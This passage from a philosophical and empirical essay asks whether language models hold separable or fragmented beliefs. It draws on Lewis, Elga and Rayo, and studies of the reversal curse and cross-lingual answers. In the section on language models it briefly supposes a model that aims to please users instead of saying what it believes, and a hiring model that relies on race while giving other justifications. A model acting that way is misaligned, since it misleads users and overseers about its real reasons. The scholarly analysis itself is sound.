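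The main alternative is a causal-historical theory, on which a word refers to whatever people first attached it to, and later speakers inherit that link. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of increasingly exaggerated tales about an ordinary man, while someone else, unknown to the storytellers, really did survive three days inside a great fish. On the description theory, "Jonah" names the man in the fish, because he fits the story. Most people judge that it names the ordinary man, as the causal-historical theory predicts. If that theory is right, the word "belief" could still refer to something even if nearly everything people thought about beliefs were false.

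Ramsey, Stich and Garon had wanted a theory somewhere between these. Stich later called that a mistake because he thought no theory of reference was correct for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, so at best the theories describe the unspoken rules behind those intuitions, and the rules may not cover every case. He suggested that readers take a theory they accept, imagine scientists replacing its claims one after another, and ask at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this soon have no clear opinion. If so, "There are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false in exactly the circumstances that eliminativists predict.

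Stich admitted that he lacked the data for a really persuasive case. Phlogiston is an awkward example for him because the theory is thoroughly discredited and people readily say that phlogiston doesn't exist.

Stich had a second argument, which doesn't depend on people being undecided. Very different kinds of causal chain connect "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks, and he thought only intuition groups them as reference. One could define a slightly different relation, reference*, which links "believes that dogs have fur" to millions of people even if ordinary reference links it to nobody. Stich saw no reason to care so much about the ordinary relation.

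Someone who rejects this general scepticism about reference can still accept that the last step of the 1990 argument is insecure. The factual questions behind the argument are whether a memory can lose one fact without losing others, and whether it can use one fact while another stays idle. Their answers do not depend on whether we call what the memory stores "beliefs".

### The same dispute about language models

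Philosophers who write about language models have mostly not required beliefs to be separate. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't designed around them. He cites Ramsey and colleagues for the opposing view but doesn't answer it. He also uses a deliberately broad notion of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can have them by representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70.

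He locates standing attitudes in the weights but doesn't require a separate set of weights for each one. He could hardly require this, because a system that believes p arguably also has a standing belief in "p or q" for every q, and a finite network can't have infinitely many separate parts.

One of Chalmers's proposals does need something like individual efficacy. He wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that would list a model's attitudes over time. An extended version would also log reasons, linking an earlier attitude to a later one wherever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. A log of Clouseau's reasoning would need a link from his belief about the train and none from his belief about the hotel. So Chalmers can define attitudes without discreteness, but his plan for explaining them assumes that they can act as separate causes.

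Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, assess language models by two older theories. Interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson, attributes beliefs and desires to a system if doing so best explains its behaviour, so it requires no internal parts. Representationalism, which they associate with Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that believing p requires an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. Such a state is discrete in a sense, but it doesn't need its own weights. It could be a passing pattern of activation, and Goldstein and Levinstein look for it there.

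They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have beliefs and desires. They think the most serious threat to the case for beliefs and desires is instability. A small change in how a user words a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and a state that guides behaviour only under some wordings may not be a belief. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, though the same weights would then have to supply every agent's standing knowledge. Another is that a model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

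Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it. The weights of a deployed model normally can't do this, but its activations do respond to what a user tells it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that a model might have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. In contrast, Ramsey and colleagues dismissed activation patterns in 1990 because they don't last.

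Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the most detailed requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for a mechanism by which a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in selecting its output. To count as belief-like, the mechanism should meet four conditions, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
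- *Coherence*: they are consistent with one another, cover combinations such as "A and B", and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading them works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on them to produce its output.

None of these conditions requires separate storage. A memory with a separate place for every belief could even fail the uniformity condition, if it recorded beliefs about cities in one code and beliefs about plants in another. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief need no internal representations and that uniformity goes against the spirit of those accounts, but they defend it on practical grounds. Evidence from a model's behaviour is limited, but researchers can inspect everything inside it, and a single method of reading beliefs would also work on subjects where nobody knows the answer in advance.

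The use criterion comes closest to what Ramsey and colleagues wanted. In a made-up example, a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side, and it recommends a newspaper instead. Such a test is informative only if it changes the mark on one sentence and leaves the others alone, so it presupposes that the marks can have separate effects, but not that the facts behind them are stored separately in the weights.

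In their 2026 survey of the field, Millière and Buckner describe a range of positions from eliminativism to realism, and none of these positions depends on whether beliefs share storage. The sceptics they describe think that attributing beliefs to a model is a mistake that comes from treating it like a person. At the realist end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models plainly answer questions, and that answering a question makes sense only against a whole network of beliefs and intentions. Because they attribute beliefs all together, their argument gives no reason to expect each belief to be separate.

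Even so, there are practical reasons to ask which belief led to a decision. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that has a language model interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model might rely on an applicant's race but justify its recommendation on other grounds, all of them true. Asking whether it believes those grounds would not reveal the problem. The company would need to know what information the model had registered about the applicant led to the recommendation, and it wouldn't matter for this purpose whether the model stored each piece separately.

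## What theories of fragmented belief require of a memory

People can hold conflicting beliefs for years without noticing. Several philosophers explain this by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments, each of which is coherent and guides the person in different contexts. A memory must keep fragments apart to some extent, but a fragment may be much larger than the single beliefs that propositional modularity requires a memory to separate.

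### Nassau Street and the railroad

The standard example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" means within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north-south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

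According to Lewis, his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One contained the belief that the street ran east-west, the other the belief that the railroad ran north-south, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. So the street and the railroad both ran east-west according to the first fragment, and north-south according to the second. Lewis counted something as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three beliefs passes this test, but their conjunction does not, because no fragment contains all three. Once the fragments came together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest.

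In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan (2021), who is not the Egan who replied to Ramsey and colleagues, describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. In each place he acts on a possible layout of Princeton, but the two layouts differ. Andy Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs would not explain this, because Lewis never acts like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout.

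Lewis left open what had kept the fragments apart. He thought it might be something about "the way [the whole body of belief] is stored" or "the way it is used". Two fragments could therefore share a store, as long as the person uses it differently in different contexts.

### Belief as a map

Like Lewis, Robert Stalnaker allows a person several belief states at once in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. Both describe a belief state by the possible worlds it leaves open, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. A fragment is then a whole picture of the world rather than a list of items. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher of the 1920s, called belief a map by which we steer. Andy Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's extension of this image, in which a fragmented believer has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times.

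In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis explains what it would mean for belief to be like a map. Suppose a sheet of paper is covered with sentences, including "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" (both are suburbs of Melbourne). Someone could tear off a scrap containing only that sentence. But if the sheet is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show that they are adjacent, and something of their size and shape. Lewis thought a connectionist network was even less like a page of sentences, and compared it to a hologram, in which each broken piece keeps a blurred version of the whole picture.

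If minds represent things as a map does, Lewis concluded, "beliefs" is "a bogus plural" that names a single state, as "the blues" does. One could still call each proposition that is true on the map a belief, but one could not then assume that a single belief can play a causal role. Someone who acts "because he believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" acts because of a whole system of belief, according to which that and much else is true.

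Lewis was willing to accept a conclusion about map-like minds close to the one Ramsey and colleagues drew about networks. He did not infer that there are no beliefs, because he thought common sense leaves open whether minds are more like maps or more like pages of sentences. His theory of fragments needs a memory that supplies different consistent pictures in different contexts, but the pictures need not have a separate part for each proposition.

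### Access tables

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) starts from the fact that people can use the same information for some purposes and not others. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second quickly tells you whose number is 545-3899. Similarly, Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when someone mentions her name, but can't come up with her name when someone asks who lives in her apartment. In another example, a witness to a crime picks out men with thin, bearded faces from line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard.

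Elga and Rayo represent such people with an *access table*, which pairs each task or prompt with the information available for it. Simplified tables for Jack and the witness follow.

| Person | Task or prompt | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number | She lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Name the person in 23-H | Nothing relevant |
| Witness | Pick the culprit from a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
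| Witness | Help an artist draw the culprit | He had a fat, beardless face |

The description must include the tasks. A second witness might pick beardless men from line-ups and help the artist draw a bearded one. If we said only that each witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he had none, we would miss the difference between them.

The witness is better evidence of fragments than Jack is. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access to information, in which a person searches a single body of information inefficiently. That might explain Jack's trouble, which would then be like trying to find a particular number in a phone book sorted by name. But an inefficient search would not by itself explain why the witness confidently gives two conflicting answers.

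An access table requires very little of a memory. Elga and Rayo say that its rows need not match any parts of the mind and that the person need not have stored the information explicitly. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. A memory that generated every answer on demand from one set of weights could have an access table.

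Elga and Rayo's later theory, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), gives each choice situation its own *credence function*, which assigns probabilities to propositions. The person chooses the option with the highest expected value under that situation's probabilities. The theory also assumes "local coherence", which ensures that obvious logical information becomes available in batches as the person's attention shifts.

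### Fragments as data structures

*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) proposes a theory of how human memory is organised, not just a convenient way to model what people do. It assumes that beliefs are stored mental representations. A fragment is a data structure that holds some of these representations and that the mind can access independently of the others. For example, someone who visits a new café opens a fragment for it and stores what they learn there in that fragment. Being reminded of the café later helps them recall what they learned.

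On this theory, having a belief and its negation in the same fragment triggers a process that removes the conflict, but the two can persist in separate fragments. People normally update one fragment at a time. The same belief may have copies in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1994 study in which Johnson and Seifert gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth withdrew this. More than 90% later recalled the correction, yet 90% still mentioned the paint or gas when answering other questions, such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people had stored the original message and the correction in different fragments, and that different questions activated different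 fragments.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't always use everything they know to answer a question. It is much weaker evidence that they store representations separately, because an atlas or an access table could describe the same answers.

Unlike the other two theories, the data-structure theory includes operations on single beliefs. If two fragments with conflicting beliefs become active together, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the fragments to merge and the mind to then delete the weaker belief or move it to another fragment. A memory can delete, move or copy one belief only if it treats that belief as a unit. On this theory, Lewis would have had two copies of his belief that the street and the railroad were parallel, and could have changed one without changing the other. On the map theory, that belief was just something that both maps showed.

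### Four requirements

Lewis's example suggests four things that a memory must do to hold two conflicting views of the same subject.

1. *Different contexts retrieve different information.* Otherwise Lewis would act on the same layout everywhere. "Context" has to include the task as well as the place and time. Andy Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which a man plays expert chess while giving his friends terrible advice about their own games.
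2. *Each fragment is coherent within itself.* On Nassau Street, Lewis's answers about the street, the railroad and the direction of north all fit together. Without this, he would have a collection of responses and no view of the town.
3. *One fragment can change without the other.* Lewis might check a compass on Nassau Street, correct his view of the town there, and still point the wrong way on the train.
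4. *Bringing both fragments to bear on one question exposes the conflict.* Both of Lewis's fragments are about the same street and railroad, so he would run into trouble if he tried to draw a single map from them.

The three kinds of theory need these to different extents. The last row of the table adds the demand that comes from propositional modularity.

| Requirement | Maps | Access tables | Data structures |
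|---|---|---|---|
| Different contexts retrieve different information | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Each fragment is coherent | Needed in full | Needed for obvious logic in the 2021 theory | Needed, but maintained by repair |
| One fragment can change alone | Natural, but not part of the definition | Allowed | Needed |
| Joint use exposes the conflict | Expected | Not needed | Needed for merging |
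| Each belief is a separate unit | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment includes everything that follows logically from it. No real memory could supply all those consequences on request, so a physical system can at best approximate such a fragment. The access table's requirement is easier to meet.

An access table describes a person at one time, so it doesn't by itself imply anything about change. But Elga and Rayo explain some sudden insights as changes in what information is available for a task. Most people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, yet have to think when someone asks for an English word ending in "mt". When they find it, information they already had becomes available for a new task. The table also need not contain a row in which two conflicting pieces of information are both available, so it does not need the fourth requirement.

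Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that the idea that fragments merge is speculative. The chess player is a problem for this idea because he uses two conflicting views of strategy at the same time and they don't merge. The fourth requirement avoids this problem because it concerns what happens when both fragments bear on a single question, such as whether he would follow his own advice.

### Separate fragments without separate beliefs

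Two fragments are functionally discrete if a person can use or revise one without the other. Propositional modularity requires the same of individual beliefs, a much finer division. The four-weight memory shows that a system can have functionally discrete fragments without having functionally discrete beliefs.

Let the key k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) stand for being on Nassau Street and k₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1) for being on the train. For each context, the memory stores one number, the compass bearing in degrees that the system uses for both the street and the railroad. East-west is 90 and north-south is 180. The weights are

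w = 90k₁ + 180k₂ = (135, −45, 135, −45)

Presenting k₁ retrieves 90 and presenting k₂ retrieves 180, although each uses all four weights. Within each context, the system uses one number to answer questions about both the street and the railroad, so its answers agree with one another and it always treats the two as parallel. A system that looks up both numbers and compares them will detect the conflict. A single look-up with the blended cue ½(k₁ + k₂) would hide it, because the memory would return the average, 135, which belongs to neither map. Subtracting 45k₁ from the weights changes the Nassau Street bearing to 45, which is northeast-southwest, but leaves the bearing on the train at 180.

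This memory meets all four requirements, at least for this tiny subject. But it cannot lose its information about the railroad and keep its information about the street in either context. If Henry's memory worked like this throughout, he could not forget where his keys were without forgetting other things too. Common sense counts the direction of the street and the direction of the railroad as separate beliefs, and allows a person to forget one without the other, even though one could call each stored number a single large belief.

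Map and access-table theories could still be true if human memory turned out to contain no separate beliefs, but the data-structure theory would be false, because it requires the mind to delete, move and copy beliefs individually.

The first two theories remain tenable partly because they do not explain Clouseau's case. His beliefs about the train and the hotel are presumably both available when he considers the butler's story, so they belong to the same fragment. A map theorist can say that Clouseau's whole map led him to accuse the butler, but under that theory cannot attribute the accusation to his belief about the train rather than his belief about the hotel.

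Access tables bring back separate beliefs only in a limited sense. Jack's two rows differ by a single fact, which is active for one prompt and idle for the other, so the fact is separated only across those two tasks. It doesn't follow that Jack could lose that fact and nothing else, or that the fact acts separately from others in the same row.

A more serious worry is that the 1990 argument would count against fragments too. If sharing weights prevented two beliefs from acting separately, it would do the same to two fragments. The map theory needs separate fragments, so the argument would threaten it as much as propositional modularity. The memory above shows that sharing weights does not prevent separate action. Fragments are safer than beliefs only if propositional modularity fails for another reason, such as a memory retrieving whole maps at a time.

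The data-structure theory also depends less on how beliefs are stored than its name suggests. Bendaña and Mandelbaum identify databases at least partly by the patterns of access they allow. They see no important difference between having two databases but being able to use only one at a time and having one database but being able to use only half of it. They describe their theory as a claim about cognitive processing, regardless of how the brain carries it out. They could therefore accept that all of a person's beliefs share the same synapses, as long as the mind can retrieve and revise each belief separately. Superposed storage alone would not refute the theory. A critic would have to show that no useful description of the memory divides it into separately usable beliefs.

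### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that talk of fragments may only redescribe the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a theorist claims that people act on a belief whenever the fragment that contains it is active. If "active" just means that the fragment is guiding their behaviour, the claim amounts only to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. If psychologists instead discover the conditions in which people use each belief, those conditions predict the behaviour, and the fragments seem to add nothing.

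Norby also doubts that fragments match the divisions psychologists find in memory. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even though the same memory system stores both.

The best reply is that a fragment links many responses together. Once we have seen Lewis point north on Nassau Street, we can predict which way he will say the railroad runs and how he will sketch the neighbourhood. A separate list of conditions for each belief would give us no reason to expect these answers to change together. The hypothesis can also be shown to be wrong. If someone corrected Lewis about the street and he kept giving the old answer about the railroad in the same context, while insisting that the two were parallel, it would be hard to credit him with a coherent map there.

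This reply works only if contexts are fairly broad, because a theorist who could posit a separate fragment for every question could fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo accept that an overly detailed access table would just list a person's dispositions. They recommend dividing situations finely enough to capture as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough to keep the description systematic. Andy Egan similarly thinks that some pattern of behaviour should rule out crediting a person with any beliefs.

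A 2008 experiment by Hupbach and colleagues, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, suggests that "active" can mean more than "guiding behaviour". People learned a list of objects and then, in a later session, a second list. Some were first reminded of the earlier session and learned the second list in the same room. When asked for the first list, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. People who had no reminder and learned the second list in a different room made fewer errors, about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reactivated the first fragment, so the new objects were added to it. If so, a fragment's activity during learning predicts later errors. But the experiment comes from research on how recalled memories change, and the result might not require fragments of belief.

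Norby also objects to the weaker claim that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some circumstances, because this is true of states other than belief too. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you let this pass and talk as if it were, so you are acting on something you don't believe.

The fourth requirement helps tell this apart from a fragment of belief. If you think about both what you went along with and what you know about the tooth, you find nothing to correct, whereas Lewis changed his mind when he put his two maps together. Elga and Rayo cannot rely on this difference, because access tables need not expose conflicts. But on their view, having information available for one task is not enough for belief. A person's access table must predict enough of the behaviour and reactions people ordinarily associate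 with the belief, and going along with one remark predicts very few of them.

Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* applies fragmentation to a problem in Bayesian accounts of scientific evidence. On those accounts, evidence that is already certain cannot make a theory more probable, so facts that scientists have long known seem unable to support a new theory. Fleisher argues that fragmentation is the best solution. If he is right, that is a good reason to use fragmented models, but it is not evidence that anyone's memory contains fragments. To get that evidence, researchers would need to specify the contexts in advance and then check whether correcting one answer also changes related answers in the same context but not those in other contexts.

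## Context-bound fragments in a shared store

The small memory kept Lewis's two maps of Princeton apart easily because its keys for Nassau Street and the train were orthogonal. Real contexts usually overlap. A question in French has a lot in common with the same question in English, and a language model playing Charles Darwin still relies on most of what it uses as an ordinary assistant. A small change to the memory's keys shows how much they can overlap before the memory fails to keep conflicting fragments apart.

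### One question in two contexts

Let one vector, q, stand for a question and another, c, for the context in which someone asks it. To make a key from them, multiply every number in q by every number in c and list the products. This list is the *tensor product*, written q ⊗ c. For example, the tensor product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is (3, 4, 6, 8). The dot product of two such keys is

(q ⊗ c) · (q′ ⊗ c′) = (q · q′)(c · c′)

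so two keys overlap strongly only if their questions and their contexts both do.

Now let the memory store "yes" (+1) for q in context c₁ and "no" (−1) for the same question in context c₂. All the vectors have length 1, and s = c₁ · c₂ measures how much the contexts overlap. The weights are

w = q ⊗ c₁ − q ⊗ c₂

and the answers are

w · (q ⊗ c₁) = 1 − s
w · (q ⊗ c₂) = s − 1

The four-weight memory can already do this, because its four orthogonal keys are the tensor products of two questions with two contexts. Storing "yes" under k₁ and "no" under k₂ gives the weights (0, 1, 0, 1), which return 1 for k₁ and −1 for k₂.

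Suppose someone then adds d(q ⊗ c₁) to the weights to revise the answer in the first context. That answer changes by d, and the answer in the second context changes by ds.

| Overlap s | Answer in first context | Answer in second context | Share of a revision that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Fragmentation is therefore a matter of degree. Error-driven training can restore the answers to 1 and −1 by multiplying the weights by 1/(1 − s), but when the overlap s is large, this makes the memory sensitive to small errors in the context vector. At s = 0.99 the factor is 100, and an error of 0.1 in the context vector can shift the answer by as much as 1.4, enough to reverse its sign.

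Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, derive a leak of the same form for a feed-forward layer. When one training step corrects the layer's outputs for two people, it also adds part of each person's correction to the other's output, in proportion to the dot product of the hidden activations that their names produce. Learning about one person can therefore interfere with learning about another who has a similar name.

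When there is little overlap, the small memory meets two of the four requirements that Lewis's example suggested. It gives different answers in different contexts, and revising one answer has little effect on the other. It does not guarantee the remaining two. Each question has its own key, so nothing makes the answers within a context fit together. An equal blend of the two contexts again hides the conflict, this time because the memory returns 0, which is also its answer to a question nobody stored.

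The formula also predicts that if a second question overlaps the first by r, the revision changes its answer by rd in the same context and by only rsd in the other. But questions with similar keys are not always the ones whose answers should change, as the side effects of model editing show.

### Other reasons for answers to vary

A language model may give different answers in different contexts without having fragments. It may have stored an answer that some questions fail to retrieve, it may have no settled answer, or it may be imitating different speakers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that a model first learns many personas from its training text, and that later training selects one of them, the assistant. The table gives the kind of evidence that would favour each explanation.

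| Explanation | What the model has | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Conflicting answers for different contexts | Each answer is stable and fits related answers in its context |
| Failed retrieval | One answer that some questions don't reach | Hints or extra reasoning bring out the same answer everywhere |
| No settled belief | No clear favourite | Repeated questions in one context get scattered answers |
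| Imitation of speakers | One view of the world, and knowledge of what others would say | The model drops the answer when challenged, and probes rate it as false |

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time*. Models trained on sentences that put the director's name before the film's title typically could not name the director when asked about the film. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

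The way models learn helps to explain it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a sentence that begins with Barrington trains a model to predict the film from her name, but not her name from the film. In the small memory's terms, her name is the key, and the reverse question uses the film as a key, under which nothing is stored. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if the training data contain only forward facts, the block of weights needed for reverse questions stays at zero.

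Some features of ordinary training text can reduce this problem. *RECALL* (2025) found that repeated passages can help a model recall earlier text from later text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the curse remains for facts that models learn from such text, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply the missing piece after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked direct questions, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and 74% when asked reverse ones, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reasoning before answering cut the gap from nine points to two.

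In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but often fail to recall it in one of them. However, a model could recognise the right answer using only the forward fact, by checking where each band on the list first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check. Editing only the forward fact could test this. If the model then stopped recognising the right answer, it had probably been relying on the forward fact.

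On either reading, failed retrieval explains the result better than fragments do. The models have trouble producing an answer, as Jack does when someone asks who lives in 23-H, rather than having two conflicting answers, as the witness did when describing the culprit in two ways.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models that had overcome the reversal curse. For newly taught facts, accuracy on reverse questions stayed near 0% after ordinary next-token training. Training that hid parts of each sentence and made the model fill them in raised accuracy to between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the method and the facts. But if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

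Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the feed-forward activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier detected nothing distinctive about the change from one to the other. They take this as a sign that the models stored each direction as a separate entry. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model is about to produce a different name in each case, which alone would make its activations differ somewhat.

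If they are right, these models divide their knowledge more finely than beliefs or fragments require. "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director was Barrington" ordinarily count as the same belief, and a fragment should contain many beliefs. ROME's edits, which change a fact in one direction only, also suggest this finer division.

### Facts that combine only when learned together

Facts from the same fragment should be easier to combine than facts from different ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a pattern like this. They invented 693 sets of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on separate texts about the marriages and the birthplaces. For 450 of the sets, the training also included questions that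 require both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They then asked the models the same kind of question about the other 243 sets.

All four models did well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they had learned both facts. Llama, however, did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

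This could mean that the model stores a fragment for each document, but Balesni and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Their documents always mentioned the marriage before the birthplace, so the model could have learned to go straight from Russ to Showing. Putting the birthplace first would distinguish between the two explanations, because a fragment would still contain both facts but next-token training would not create the direct link.

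For facts learned in separate documents, they suspect that the model represents Hay one way as the answer to a question and another way as the subject of one. The vector for Hay as an answer may then be no use for looking up the second fact. Writing the name down solves this problem because the model can then read it as a subject. Wang and Sun propose a similar explanation for the reversal curse. In their experiments, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts well when each person or thing had its own single vector instead of a name spelled out in tokens. These transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure where 1 means always ranking the right answer first.

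A model can sometimes combine facts it learned separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts from its original training when it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts that link invented people to real things, such as their favourite programming languages. They then asked questions that required a second fact from its original training, such as who created the language. Averaged over 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. The researchers could not explain why it helps so much for one of the facts to come from the original training. One possibility is that ordinary text mentions a language such as Scala in so many roles that the model's different representations of it become better matched.

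None of these facts conflict, and step-by-step reasoning is enough to join them. This pattern fits failed retrieval within a single pass better than it fits fragments.

### Different answers in different languages

Conflicting answers would be better evidence of fragments, and models often give them when asked the same question in different languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The model might seem to have a separate set of beliefs about Canada that it uses in Chinese.

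They looked for the source of such errors with the *logit lens*, which shows what word a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. They tested Llama 2 in 12 languages and a smaller model, BLOOM, in seven, using a set of 2,619 facts. In the middle layers, the right answer usually ranked high whatever the language of the question. In the Canadian example, these layers favoured "Ottawa" in English. The error arose in the final layers, which convert the answer into the language of the question. This suggests that the model had one stored answer but lost it during the conversion.

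To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues replaced the final layers' work with a simple linear map. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This removed only about 15% of the errors, so many of the rest may have another cause. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) identifies a second kind of failure, in which the model never forms the right intermediate answer in English. Those failures are more compatible with the idea that some knowledge is tied to a language.

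Even so, different languages don't seem to keep fragments well separated in these two models. For the same question in English and another language, the similarity between middle-layer activations peaked at around 0.8. If we treat this as the overlap s, conflicting answers would shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, and 80% of a revision in one language would carry over to the other. These figures are rough, because real layers are not linear and every prompt ended with the same phrase, "The answer is:", in its own language.

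Some facts learned in one language do seem hard to recall in another. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models on facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, report that on this test leading models, when answering without reasoning, consistently failed to recall such facts in other languages. Again, the information is missing in the other languages rather than contradicted.

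Researchers have to ask each question many times to tell fragments from the lack of a settled belief. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) did this with four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, varying the wording and taking ten answers at each of two levels of randomness. It found systematic instability across languages. The key comparison is between the variation within each language and the difference between languages. A model that answers "Ottawa" nine times out of ten in English and "Toronto" nine times out of ten in Chinese has a settled answer in each language. If its Chinese answers were instead spread over four cities, it might have no settled answer in Chinese.

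The language of a question can also affect the answer when the model has stored neither version. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two documents in different languages that disagreed about a fact. The facts dated from after each model's training data ended, and the model got them wrong without the documents. The models tended to follow the document in the language of the question. So a difference between languages does not by itself show that a model has stored two versions. Models also do not always deal with the conflict when both versions are in the prompt, although the fourth requirement would lead one to expect them to.

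### Separate copies of the same knowledge

Howe and Wingate provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn the same thing more than once. They trained small models on English text written in up to eight codes. Each code had its own token for every word or piece of a word, so the codes shared no tokens. With eight codes, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to perform as well as it did with one code, even though it could have learned the content once and used it in every code.

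The models could share content between codes, since the extra burden disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting vectors in every code. Translations helped much less. The models quickly learned to translate between codes almost perfectly, but in most cases they still gained little from the overlap in content.

A similar problem appeared with two formats in ordinary English. Howe and Wingate trained a model with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. After training on biographies alone, it recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. Adding the same facts as questions and answers cut biography recall to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. Putting the two formats in separate codes raised biography recall to 51.5%. The questions and answers had taken up capacity instead of reinforcing the biographies.

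This is good evidence that knowledge can be tied to a format, at least in small models, though Howe and Wingate caution that the effect might disappear in larger ones. Their codes are also an extreme case, since they share no tokens and their vectors start out unrelated. And separate copies that agree don't show that a model can hold conflicting fragments. A further experiment could give someone a different birthplace in each code, together with related facts such as a home country and a first language. If the model kept both versions and answered related questions consistently within each code, failed retrieval would not explain the result.

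### Playing a character

When a model plays Darwin, it may say that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. The model could hold a Victorian fragment of belief, or it could only know what Darwin would have said. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They collected false statements that each of 15 personas, ten of them historical figures, would have believed.

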